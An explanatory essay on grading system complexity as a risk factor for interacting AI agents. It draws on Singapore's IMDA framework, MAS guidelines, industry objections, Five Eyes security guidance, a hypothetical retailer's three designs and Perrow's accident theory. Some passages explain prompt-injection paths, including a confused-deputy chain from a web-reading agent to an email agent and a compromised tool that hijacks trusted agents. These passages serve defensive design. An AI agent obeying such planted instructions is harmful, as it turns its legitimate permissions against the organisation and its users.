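# System Complexity as a Risk Factor in Deploying Interacting AI Agents

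## What makes a system of AI agents complex

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. It is usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Organisations increasingly run several agents together, so that one agent's output becomes another's instructions without human intervention. System complexity describes how many parts of such a system can act and affect each other, and how hard it is to predict their joint behaviour from the individual parts. Some risk frameworks now treat it as a risk factor in its own right, including the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator.

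An organisation that has tested each agent and found each one acceptable still needs to know when connecting them would create a system riskier than its parts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". This is a fairly weak claim about what can be inferred from tests of single agents. A system could also be safer than its parts, and the same researchers note that several agents voting on an answer can correct one agent's mistake. It is therefore useful to know which connections increase risk, and how.

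There is little evidence from working systems, partly because few exist. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). As of mid-2026, most of these organisations had several agents but were not deliberately connecting them. Coding tools were an exception, since a lead agent often hands sub-tasks to worker agents. Office assistants also sometimes interacted by accident in a shared calendar or document. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), errors can spread and grow as agents interact, but empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems remains limited.

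### Agents, links and loops

An agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. "Plans" here means producing output that would count as planning if a person produced it. The surrounding software turns that output into an action, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the result back to the model. A program that sends text through a language model in a predetermined sequence has no such cycle, and most writers call it a workflow. An agentic system consists of one or more deployed agents together with their tools, memory, rules and human overseers.

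Two agents are coupled if one's behaviour can depend on the other's. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues count any channel as a link, whether a call from one program to another, a message in ordinary English or a file that both agents can edit. The link can also run through the outside world. If one agent sets prices and another reads sales figures, they influence each other through customers, even if they never communicate directly. A diagram of which agents message each other would not show this link.

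Coupling is tight when one part's failure reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. Two agents are loosely coupled if they exchange a file overnight and someone reads it in the morning before either agent acts on it. If they exchange the same file every minute and act on it immediately, they are tightly coupled, although a diagram of the system would look the same in both cases.

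A cascade is the spread of one fault from part to part. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes a hypothetical case from manufacturing in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The procurement agent orders materials for the larger number, the planning agent rearranges the factory around it, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake, and it spread this far because the other agents did their own jobs competently with the wrong number.

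A feedback loop is different because it needs no initial mistake. In such a loop, a system's output returns, directly or through the world, as part of its input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. A thermostat is the standard example of a balancing loop. When the room warms up, the heating switches off and the temperature comes back down. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker creates a reinforcing loop, in which each pass makes the sound louder even though the microphone and loudspeaker both work as intended.

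Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that tests of each part alone do not reveal. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends partly on how good the tests were. Hammond and colleagues also use the word in a much stronger sense, for goals or capabilities that a group of agents has but no member has. Agents can fill a warehouse with goods that nobody wants without any such goals or capabilities.

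Most frameworks divide risk into the likelihood of a harm and its impact, meaning how severe it would be. Complexity mainly affects likelihood. Reid and colleagues (2026) use "risk factor" to mean a condition that makes failure more likely without being a failure, so an organisation can have one and still deploy successfully. Impact depends more on what the system can affect, such as payments, patient records, or contracts that nobody can cancel. Complexity can also increase impact, however, because a fault that reaches five parts of a business usually does more harm than the same fault in one.

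### Sequential, supervisor and swarm

IMDA describes three simple ways to arrange several agents, and notes that real systems often mix them.

In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output is the next agent's input. This suits well-defined work with known steps. An error can pass to later agents but not back to earlier ones, unless the last agent's actions change what the first agent sees next time.

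In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates specialists and calls on them as needed. The supervisor can keep track of the whole job, but it is also a weak point. The specialists generally see only their own sub-task (Reid et al., 2025), so they have little chance of noticing if the supervisor splits the work badly.

In a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other when they see a need. This can help with open-ended work, where several lines of inquiry are worth pursuing at once, but nobody can specify in advance which agent will respond to which, or in what order. The 2025 report separates swarms, whose members share one problem, from what Reid and colleagues call a distributed autonomous task force, whose members each keep a standing job such as inventory or logistics and coordinate when their jobs overlap. IMDA's description of a swarm is broad enough to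 cover both, but the difference matters for risk because agents with separate standing jobs can work against each other while each meets its own target.

The number of agents is a poor guide to a system's complexity. In many customer-service systems, a routing agent picks a specialist and hands over the entire conversation. Only one agent is active at a time, so Reid and colleagues see very little room for interaction failures. Splitting up work can also be a safety measure, because the organisation can give each agent only the tools and permissions its task requires. IMDA, a regulator that is also concerned about complexity, warns against a single "all-powerful" agent in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and recommends several narrow ones. Narrower permissions limit the damage any one agent can do, but organisations have to weigh this benefit against the extra links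 between agents, which add ways for them to interact unexpectedly.

### Hard tasks, opaque models, autonomous agents

IMDA distinguishes a complex system from a hard task, though people often call a system complex when they mean that its task is hard. IMDA judges a task by the number of steps and how much analysis each one takes. A single agent can take on a hard task, such as applying a subtle data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders. It may well get the answer wrong, but it has no other agents to interact with.

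Opacity is a property of the model inside an agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does or predict how it will fail. This makes a system harder to predict, but understanding each model would not be enough to predict how the agents behave together. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a textbook rule, open for anyone to read, by which a program learns through trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Under modest conditions, a program that learns alone this way will reach the best strategy. Several such learners with partly conflicting interests can keep adjusting to one another in cycles and never settle, so knowing the rule is no longer enough to predict where the group will end up.

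Autonomy is the degree to which an agent chooses its own steps, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from action-space, which is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do. A single agent that is free to browse the web, write code and release it to customers has high autonomy and a wide action-space, but the system has few components. Several agents that each follow a strict procedure can still form a loop. In practice, autonomy, action-space and complexity tend to occur together and intensify each other, because an agent with more freedom can respond to other agents in more ways.

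### An invented retailer and its three designs

Suppose a retailer sells household goods and wants software to forecast sales, order stock and set prices. It considers three designs that do the same job with the same language model, so the difficulty of the task and the opacity of the model stay constant.

In Design A, one agent follows a fixed procedure. It reads the sales and stock records, updates the forecast, adjusts prices by a written rule, and drafts an order. A person in the buying team approves each order before it goes out.

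Design B has a supervisor agent and three specialists. Once a day the supervisor calls the forecasting, ordering and pricing agents, always in that order. The specialists never contact each other. Each returns its result to the supervisor, which passes on whatever the next one needs.

Design C removes the supervisor. The forecasting, ordering and pricing agents message each other freely, read and write a shared memory, and act every hour without waiting for a person. In IMDA's terms, this is a swarm, though each agent keeps its own fixed role.

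Now suppose that the shop running Design C holds a little too much laundry detergent.

1. The pricing agent's job is to clear surplus stock. It finds a surplus and cuts the price.
2. Shoppers buy more detergent, and many of them fill a cupboard for weeks ahead.
3. The forecasting agent's job is to project demand from recent sales. Sales are climbing, so it raises the forecast and writes the new figure to the shared memory.
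4. The ordering agent's job is to keep enough stock to meet the forecast. It places a larger order.
5. The delivery arrives some days later. By then many shoppers have all the detergent they need, and sales have fallen below the forecast. The surplus is now bigger than the one that started the sequence, so the pricing agent cuts the price again.

The pile of detergent grows because of how the three agents interact, not because any of them misread a number, invented a fact or disobeyed an instruction. The pricing agent should cut the price when there is a surplus, and the forecasting agent should raise its forecast when sales rise. An ordering agent that ignored a higher forecast would fail its test.

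A competent human forecaster knows that a discount inflates sales and corrects for it, and the forecasting agent would be better if it did the same. But even without that correction, it would do well in a shop whose prices seldom change. The flaw matters only when the agent works alongside one that changes prices every hour, so a test of the forecasting agent alone gives nobody a reason to look for it.

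Design C also has a balancing loop, which is probably the one the designers had in mind. A surplus lowers the price, the lower price increases sales, and the extra sales reduce the surplus. The longer loop, through the forecast and the order, has the opposite effect. Which loop dominates depends on how strongly each agent reacts and how long deliveries take. Engineers express a loop's strength as its gain, the factor by which each pass around the loop multiplies a deviation.

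The longer feedback loop runs through shoppers, so Designs A and B have it as well as the swarm. In Design B, the agents can respond to a change in sales only once a day, and the supervisor has the discount, the forecast and the order in one place. In Design A, the buyer who has to approve an unusually large order can ask why the shop is discounting a product it is also stocking up on. Design C has no point where this information comes together, and its agents act dozens of times before the first delivery arrives. Free messaging also makes the problem worse, though less obviously. If the pricing agent reports that detergent is selling fast and the forecast agrees, the ordering agent receives two signals that look independent but come from the same discount.

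Adding a human approver to Design C would reduce its autonomy but might do less to stop the loop than hoped. A person who sees only an order, supported by a good-faith forecast and real sales, has good reason to approve it.

Agents doing the same three jobs can also fail together without a loop. In a hypothetical retail case from Reid and colleagues (2025), a forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for retro games consoles and tells an inventory agent and a pricing agent simultaneously. The inventory agent orders heavily, assuming prices will hold, while the pricing agent raises them by 250 per cent. Demand collapses just as the stock arrives. The two reactions are each sensible but conflict once, and a rule that one agent must wait for the other would probably prevent this. The rule would not remove the detergent loop, which occurs even in Design B, where the agents act in a fixed order.

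Afterwards the retailer may want to know which agent caused the surplus, but its logs will contain no obviously bad entry. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation in their 2026 glossary, meaning that the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers test for behaviour that arises between agents, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. A system-level test of Design C would have to run all the agents together, as they will run in the shop, until a delivery has arrived and the pricing agent has reacted to it. A test that stopped after the first order would show brisk sales and well-stocked shelves, and would miss the surplus.

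## Published criteria for grading complexity

IMDA added system complexity to its list of risk factors in version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026 after hearing from more than 60 companies. Banking regulators were already asking about the complexity of individual models, and cyber security agencies in five countries now warn about complexity in agentic systems. These bodies do not all mean the same thing by complexity, so a retailer choosing between Designs A, B and C would get different answers depending on whose criteria it used.

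### Singapore's ten factors

IMDA lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood, and says an organisation may need others. The table shortens IMDA's illustrations.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data, especially if it remembers them between sessions |
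| Access to external systems | Impact | Uses only internal or sealed-off tools | Sends data to other companies' services |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database, or has a few set tools | Changes the database, or can operate any program on a computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
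| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Access to external systems | Likelihood | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | The organisation built it and can see all of it | A vendor runs it and discloses little |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through a sequence of steps | Several agents interact, decide together or hand work to each other |

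Access to external systems appears twice because it affects both how bad a failure is and how likely it is. An agent that sends data out can make a failure worse by leaking the data or flooding another company's service with requests. An agent that reads material from outside is more likely to fail because it is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will process.

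IMDA provides no scores, weights or rule for combining the factors. One organisation could add up points, another could go by the worst factor, and a third could write out its reasoning, and all three would be following the framework. This does little harm for most factors, because it is obvious what makes the risk higher or lower. For example, permission to change a database is riskier than permission to read it. System complexity is harder to grade because IMDA's description covers several things that do not always occur together.

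### What counts as a complex system

IMDA gives two examples of what makes a system complex: several agents that make decisions autonomously, and feedback loops. It says a combination of other factors, such as hard tasks and greater autonomy, can also make a system complex. According to IMDA, complexity leads to more unpredictable and emergent behaviour because components interact in unexpected ways.

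Part of IMDA's reasoning is that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents work together and each can respond differently to the same input. This is true, but the number of outcomes is a weak guide to risk. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, yet the number of heads is fairly easy to predict. Risk depends more on how many of the outcomes are harmful and whether something pushes the system towards them. The detergent surplus in Design C is quite predictable for anyone who has drawn the loop. IMDA's narrower claim, that tests of each agent alone cannot predict such behaviour, is better supported. IMDA also acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create risks of a different kind.

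IMDA's illustration contrasts one agent following a sequence with several agents that interact freely, so the number of agents and their freedom change together. Design B, in which a supervisor calls three specialists in a fixed order, lies between the two, but IMDA does not say where.

Feedback loops raise a similar problem, because they appear in the description but not in the illustration. Even Design A, which has only one agent, is part of the loop that runs through shoppers. An assessor using the illustration would call Design A simple, while one using the description would find one of the two signs of complexity that IMDA names.

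IMDA lists complexity only under likelihood, although it also expects it to compound "any negative effects". An assessor who follows the table exactly may therefore not raise the impact rating, even when one wrong forecast can now affect prices, orders and warehouse space.

The ten factors do not include speed, although IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that agents can act too quickly for anyone to catch a mistake before it does harm. An organisation that graded only the listed factors would give the same result to agents that act every minute and otherwise identical agents that act overnight. The list also omits tight coupling. IMDA does not claim that the list is complete, so an organisation can, and probably should, add a factor for the time available to intervene.

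Having no threshold avoids some misclassifications. A rule that four or more agents make a system complex would count a customer-service system in which only one agent is ever active, and it would exclude two pricing agents that keep reacting to each other. But without any scale, two teams in the same company can grade the same system differently and have no way to settle the disagreement.

### How Dayos sorts its tickets

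Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company in IMDA's own case studies, assessed risk without considering system complexity. The company replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads each internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

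About 60 per cent of tickets fell into Tier 1, which includes password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution, and the user confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Tier 2 holds another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between programs. The agent investigates these and suggests a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and the release of new software.

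Dayos had a good reason to leave complexity out. All the tickets it was sorting go through the same system, and a factor with the same value for every ticket cannot help to sort them. Its question about human review also partly accounts for complexity, because a reviewer who sees only the ticket cannot realistically check an action that has consequences in several other systems.

The method would work less well for agents that react to each other, because it scores one type of action at a time. Suppose the retailer used it for Design C. A price cut on detergent is minor and the shop can reverse it within the hour, and a new forecast is only a number in a shared memory, so both would go into Tier 1. Orders might go into Tier 2, where a buyer would have good reason to approve them. The detergent would still pile up even if every tier worked as intended, because nobody would have scored the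 sequence of actions. The sequence is also harder to reverse than its steps, since shoppers would still have the detergent they had stocked up on after the shop raised the price again.

### Impact, complexity and reliance

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines for how financial institutions manage AI risk. Institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, according to the announcement carried by Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). They would then apply stricter controls to uses rated higher in this assessment, which MAS calls a risk materiality assessment.

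Institutions would assess materiality both before controls are applied (inherent materiality) and after (residual materiality), according to *Singapore*, the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the consultation. Reliance is how far the institution depends on AI, for instance to make the final decision. *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), by the compliance consultancy Waystone, explains complexity in terms of opaque models and difficulties with data.

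On that reading, complexity is mostly a property of the model and its data, while IMDA focuses on how agents interact. An opaque model working alone would score high on the first and low on the second, and the reverse would be true of a few short pricing rules that respond to each other's prices.

In March 2026 MAS published a handbook on putting the proposals into practice, produced by an industry project called MindForge. MindForge's consortium had 24 members, including banks and insurers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The handbook follows the structure of the proposed guidelines. Its part on risk management covers the materiality assessment, along with finding and listing the institution's uses of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*.

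MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. The criteria of impact, complexity and reliance come from the version MAS put out for consultation, so an institution preparing for 2027 should work from the final wording.

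Other banking supervisors use complexity to grade models too. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, expects banks to rate each model by its materiality and complexity. Canada's Guideline E-23, which applies from May 2027, lists complexity as a factor in a model's risk rating. Both start from the individual model, so a bank that used several agents would still have to decide whether to rate each model, each agent or the whole arrangement.

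### The industry's objection

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 member firms, opposed using complexity as a main criterion. In its response to the MAS consultation, ASIFMA (2026) reported that most members would base the grade on impact and reliance, and use complexity only to adjust it.

ASIFMA argues in part that complexity does not track harm, since a simple model that affects clients directly may be high-risk and a complicated internal tool may be low-risk. It also expects any measure of complexity to become outdated as the technology develops. It objects to treating every AI agent as inherently complex because the label would then do little to distinguish one agent from another.

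ASIFMA's first point is correct, but it proves less than ASIFMA needs. Any single factor fails the same test. A payment system, for example, has a high potential impact but may still be low-risk if it almost never fails. A risk factor only has to make harm more likely when other things are equal, and ASIFMA's example changes the stakes along with the complexity. A fair comparison would pair a simple tool with a complex one that has the same stakes. ASIFMA offers no data on such pairs, and IMDA gives none with its factor table.

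ASIFMA is also arguing mainly about technical sophistication, and its objection is much weaker against complexity in IMDA's sense. Its own response suggests this, since ASIFMA answers a later question by asking MAS for more guidance on multi-agent systems, including how risks grow as they pass along a chain of agents. A regulator could hardly give that guidance without some way to describe how the agents connect.

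The best reply to ASIFMA is that an impact rating may be wrong if the assessor hasn't first traced the connections between agents. The retailer's forecasting agent only writes a number to a shared memory, so on its own it seems to have almost no impact, but a wrong forecast could do a lot of harm if an ordering agent acts on it without asking anyone.

ASIFMA's complaint about labelling is still valid, because if every agent counts as complex, the criterion only separates agents from other software. Useful criteria would have to distinguish Design B from Design C. ASIFMA would prefer to treat complexity as a secondary factor, which is close to IMDA's approach of making it one of ten factors. The remaining disagreement is whether complexity alone should ever move a system into a higher tier. It probably should not if the system can do very little damage even when all its agents fail together.

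ASIFMA raises a more practical problem about inventories, the lists of AI uses that institutions would have to keep. It asks whether several agents running on one underlying system need separate entries, and worries that this would make the list unmanageable. The answer also matters for safety. If the retailer registered its forecasting, ordering and pricing agents separately, each could receive a modest grade, and no entry would cover the loop between them.

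### Complexity as a security problem

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats complexity mainly as something that makes a system hard to defend. The agencies point out that information flows constantly between AI and ordinary software, which makes it difficult to separate AI risks from other cyber risks. A fault or an attack in one component can then affect every later step.

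Unlike IMDA's factor table, this guidance mentions tight coupling directly. The agencies expect tightly coupled components to make failures of the whole system more likely, because small incompatibilities that nobody noticed can bring it down. They discuss the connections between agents, tools and the outside world under the heading of structural risk, and give a hypothetical example:

1. Planning, retrieval and execution agents hand tasks to each other with little checking. A small flaw in the software that coordinates them makes them plan the same work again and again.
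2. The repeated messages and tool calls use up computing resources, and parts of the system begin to fail.
3. Some agents produce false outputs as a result, and the agents after them accept these as true.
4. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.
5. The instructions compromise a second agent. The others trust it, so false information spreads and sensitive data become accessible.

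Many things would have to go wrong in this scenario, and the agencies do not estimate how often that would happen. The scenario is still useful because the original flaw is small and would look like a performance problem. An assessor who graded each flaw only on its own severity would miss it.

The agencies also note that some agentic systems can create new agents to handle sub-tasks. An assessor who counts the agents on a design diagram may therefore count fewer than the system will run. It makes more sense to grade such a system on the largest arrangement its agents could create, and to set a limit on that arrangement.

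The agencies' guidance has no scale for complexity either. It recommends that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give it broad or unrestricted access. Even a complex system can do little harm if it is confined to harmless tasks, but somebody has to decide which tasks are low-risk, and that is hard because the risk depends on what each tool is connected to. In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a seemingly low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow. Because the agent has broad access to finance systems and contracts, the attacker can then change contracts and approve payments.

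### One powerful agent or several narrow ones

IMDA counts multiple agents as a sign of complexity, but for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, it advises using several narrow agents instead of one powerful one. OpenClaw launched with few security controls, and IMDA also advises organisations not to use it in its default configuration for critical work, including financial transactions.

The two positions are compatible, because narrower permissions mainly reduce impact, while extra links between agents mainly raise likelihood. An organisation gains from dividing permissions if the reduction in impact outweighs the rise in likelihood, which depends much more on the links between the agents than on their number.

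Suppose someone splits an assistant into two agents. One reads the web and has no access to email, and the other sends email and never reads the web. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page can reach only the first agent, which cannot send email. But if the first agent passes its notes to the second as free text, and the second acts on whatever it reads, the notes can carry the planted instruction. The attacker can then use both agents' permissions, even though the permissions are still separate. Security specialists call the second agent a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who should not have them.

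The division is much more useful if the notes can contain only a few fixed fields, such as a date and a price, and if software outside both agents checks them. Shared memory weakens the division. IMDA warns that multi-agent systems often need to share context and intermediate results, which makes sensitive data more likely to reach a less secure agent. The Five Eyes agencies call it critical to give each agent only the access it needs, but they also warn that every added component gives attackers another way in.

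Sometimes an extra agent is a safeguard. Dayos may let its agent handle some Tier 3 tickets in future if measures such as multi-agent verification prove effective in practice. If an organisation added a point for every agent, a verifying agent would raise the system's grade even though it made the system safer.

Narrow permissions do not help with every problem, though. In Design C, the pricing agent may only change prices, the forecasting agent may only update forecasts, and the ordering agent may only place orders. IMDA recommends this kind of division for OpenClaw. The division would limit the damage if an attacker took over the pricing agent, but it would not stop the detergent loop, because every agent in the loop stays within its permissions.

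### Grading Designs A, B and C

The MAS guidelines would not apply to the retailer because it is not a bank, but its three designs are useful for testing both sets of criteria. We assume that Design B, like Design C, sends its orders without approval. The low, medium and high grades are illustrative, since IMDA does not provide any. The MAS complexity row uses Waystone's interpretation.

| Criterion | Design A | Design B | Design C |
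|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA: impact factors | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
| IMDA: autonomy | Low | Medium | High |
| IMDA: task complexity | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| IMDA: system complexity | Low or medium | Anywhere from low to high | High |
| MAS: impact | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| MAS: complexity | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| MAS: reliance | Low or medium | High | High |

IMDA's remaining likelihood factors, exposure to external systems and use of an outside provider, are the same for all three designs.

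Under the Singapore framework, Design C is clearly the riskiest. It matches IMDA's illustration of a complex system almost word for word, and its agents have the most freedom. Design A is safer in most respects because its agent follows a procedure and only drafts the orders.

Assessors would disagree about Design B. One might count four agents, including the supervisor, and grade its complexity high. Another might grade it low because the specialists never contact each other and always run in the same order, so the system behaves much like a single agent working through a sequence. A third might notice the loop through shoppers and grade it medium. All three could defend their grade from IMDA's text. The second assessor best describes how the agents communicate, but the third has identified the feature most likely to fill the warehouse.

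The MAS criteria separate Design A from the other two because only in Design A does a person make the final decision on orders. They do not separate Design B from Design C, because both place orders without a person and both use the same model and data, which makes their complexity the same on Waystone's interpretation. If an assessor instead treated all agents as complex, as ASIFMA fears, all three designs would be rated high on complexity, and B and C would still be tied. An assessor could break the tie by considering the complexity of the system as well as the model. The guidelines give some room for this, since Baker McKenzie describe them as applying to use cases, systems and models, but the assessor would then be adding something close to IMDA's factor to the MAS criteria.

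Assessors can also disagree about how to treat the buyer's approval in Design A. If it is part of the design, reliance on the AI is low from the start. If it is a control, an assessment of inherent materiality should ignore it, and Design A then looks like a single agent that sends its own orders. The choice matters because a buyer who approves 300 orders a day may stop reading them, and an assessor who had treated the approval as a control would have a reason to check whether the buyer still does.

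Design B acts once a day and Design C acts every hour. This may be the most important difference for the detergent, but neither set of criteria directly measures it.

### Counting the same risk twice

Autonomy, task complexity and system complexity overlap. IMDA's definition includes some of this overlap because it treats hard tasks and greater autonomy as things that make a system complex. The overlap causes problems when an organisation assigns points to each factor.

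Suppose the retailer scores each of the three factors from 1 to 3, adds them up and gives any system with 8 points or more a special review for interaction failures. Its agent that negotiates with suppliers chooses its own approach, and scores 3 for autonomy and 3 for task complexity. Because IMDA allows this combination to count as system complexity, the assessor adds another 3, for a total of 9. The three agents caught in the detergent loop follow strict scripts to forecast, order and set prices. As a system, they score 1 for autonomy, 1 for task complexity and 3 for system complexity, for a total of 5.

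The negotiating agent is sent to a review for interaction failures even though it has no other agents to interact with, while the three scripted agents are not sent, though the negotiating agent may well be the riskier system overall. Without the repeated points, the negotiating agent would score 7 and avoid this review, but the scripted agents would still miss it when they need it. Because a total does not show which kind of risk produced it, the retailer would do better to let a high system complexity score trigger the review directly.

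A link between two autonomous agents may be more dangerous than the same link between two scripted ones, and an assessor should count that added danger even if the criteria overlap. But one fact should raise two scores only if the second score reflects another way the system could fail.

One way to classify a risk is to imagine that each agent keeps its task and freedom but no longer affects the others. If the risk would disappear, it belongs under system complexity; otherwise, it belongs under another factor. The negotiating agent would be as risky as before, so its risk belongs under another factor. The detergent surplus would stop growing because the forecast would no longer rise with every discount, so that risk counts as complexity. The supervisor in Design B could still split the work badly, but its mistake would no longer reach the specialists, so that risk counts as complexity too.

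Assessors can also avoid some disputes by writing down the facts behind a grade. Even if they never agree on whether Design B is "medium", they can agree that it has four agents, that the supervisor relays every result, that prices affect the next forecast through sales, and that rounds of decisions are a day apart.

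## Accident theory and its critics

Design C stands out because its agents interact freely and nothing makes them pause. These features closely match the two variables in the best-known theory of accidents in complex technology, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them.

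Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators' trained response made matters worse. More than half the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

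### Perrow's argument

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail.
2. Designers therefore add alarms, backups and other safeguards, which deal with most single failures.
3. In some systems, two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw. No safeguard or training covers the combination, and the operators cannot make sense of it at the time. Perrow calls this property interactive complexity.
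4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening.
5. A system with both properties will therefore have such an accident sooner or later. Perrow calls it a system accident, or a normal accident.

Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable result of how the system is built. He still expects them to be rare, and far less frequent than accidents in which one component breaks.

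The last step of the argument is the weakest. An event with a fixed chance of happening each year becomes almost certain eventually, but that could take 10,000 years, and few systems run that long. People also change systems after near misses, so the yearly chance may not stay fixed. The argument gives good reason to doubt that any amount of care can make such a system perfectly safe, but it does not show that an accident is likely within the system's lifetime.

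### The grid

Perrow uses the two variables to draw a grid with four cells. Assembly lines and post offices are loosely coupled and linear, which is his word for the opposite of complex. Faults at different points on an assembly line don't interact in surprising ways, and the work can wait. Dams are linear but tightly coupled. When a dam breaks, people understand what has gone wrong but can't contain it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled. Their parts affect each other in unexpected ways, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expects system accidents in them.

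Design A belongs with the assembly line because it has one agent, a written procedure and a buyer who can hold an order for a day. The feedback loop through shoppers doesn't fit this classification, since Perrow lists such loops among the signs of complexity.

Design B is harder to place. Its agents always run in the same order, which Perrow counts as tight coupling, but the day between rounds gives it slack, which he counts as loose. It probably belongs near Design A, a little closer to the complex side.

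Design C is clearly complex by Perrow's criteria. It has feedback loops, a memory that all the agents share, and controls that affect each other. Its information is also indirect, because the ordering agent gets information about shoppers only through a forecast. The coupling is tight between the agents, which act every hour, and looser in the warehouse, where deliveries take days. Design C therefore falls in the same cell as the nuclear plant, but near the edge. The retailer could move it out of that cell by making large orders wait overnight.

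Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is little time and only the top of the organisation can see everything, but a complex system needs local control, because only people close to the work can understand an odd combination of small failures. Design B gives control to a supervisor, which sees all the results but may not be able to interpret a strange pattern in one product. Design C leaves control with the agents, which can react to the pattern, but none of them is responsible for the whole. Perrow found no clear solution except to redesign the system.

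### Safeguards that add hazards

Adding a safety device, the usual response to risk, also adds a part that can fail or interact with the others. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Part of the core melted, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson recount in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011).

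The retailer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it adds a fourth agent to Design C to prevent empty shelves, and this agent increases the order for any product that is selling unusually fast. Discounted detergent sells unusually fast, so the agent would enlarge orders that were already too big. It would still pass any test of whether it prevents empty shelves.

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended this part of the theory to backup people as well as backup equipment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that extra guards could make a site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three mechanisms and tests them in a simulation:

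- Common-mode error is a single fault that defeats every component at once. Each new guard might secretly work for the attackers, and one insider could be enough to defeat the whole force.
- Social shirking happens when people do less because they expect someone else to act.
- Overcompensation happens when people feel safer and take more risks as a result.

In a retailer's ordering system, an agent that checks other agents' work could cause three problems. If it uses the same model as the forecasting agent, it may accept that agent's mistakes, which would be a common-cause failure. A buyer who knows that the checking agent has approved an order may only glance at it. The retailer may also allow larger orders because they have been checked.

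Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of an added check depends on how strong they are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that the mechanisms were real but pointed out that Sagan had assumed their strength. In one of Sagan's examples, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The force then became far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's example, and its effectiveness never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness soon reached almost 100 per cent and stayed there well beyond 15 guards.

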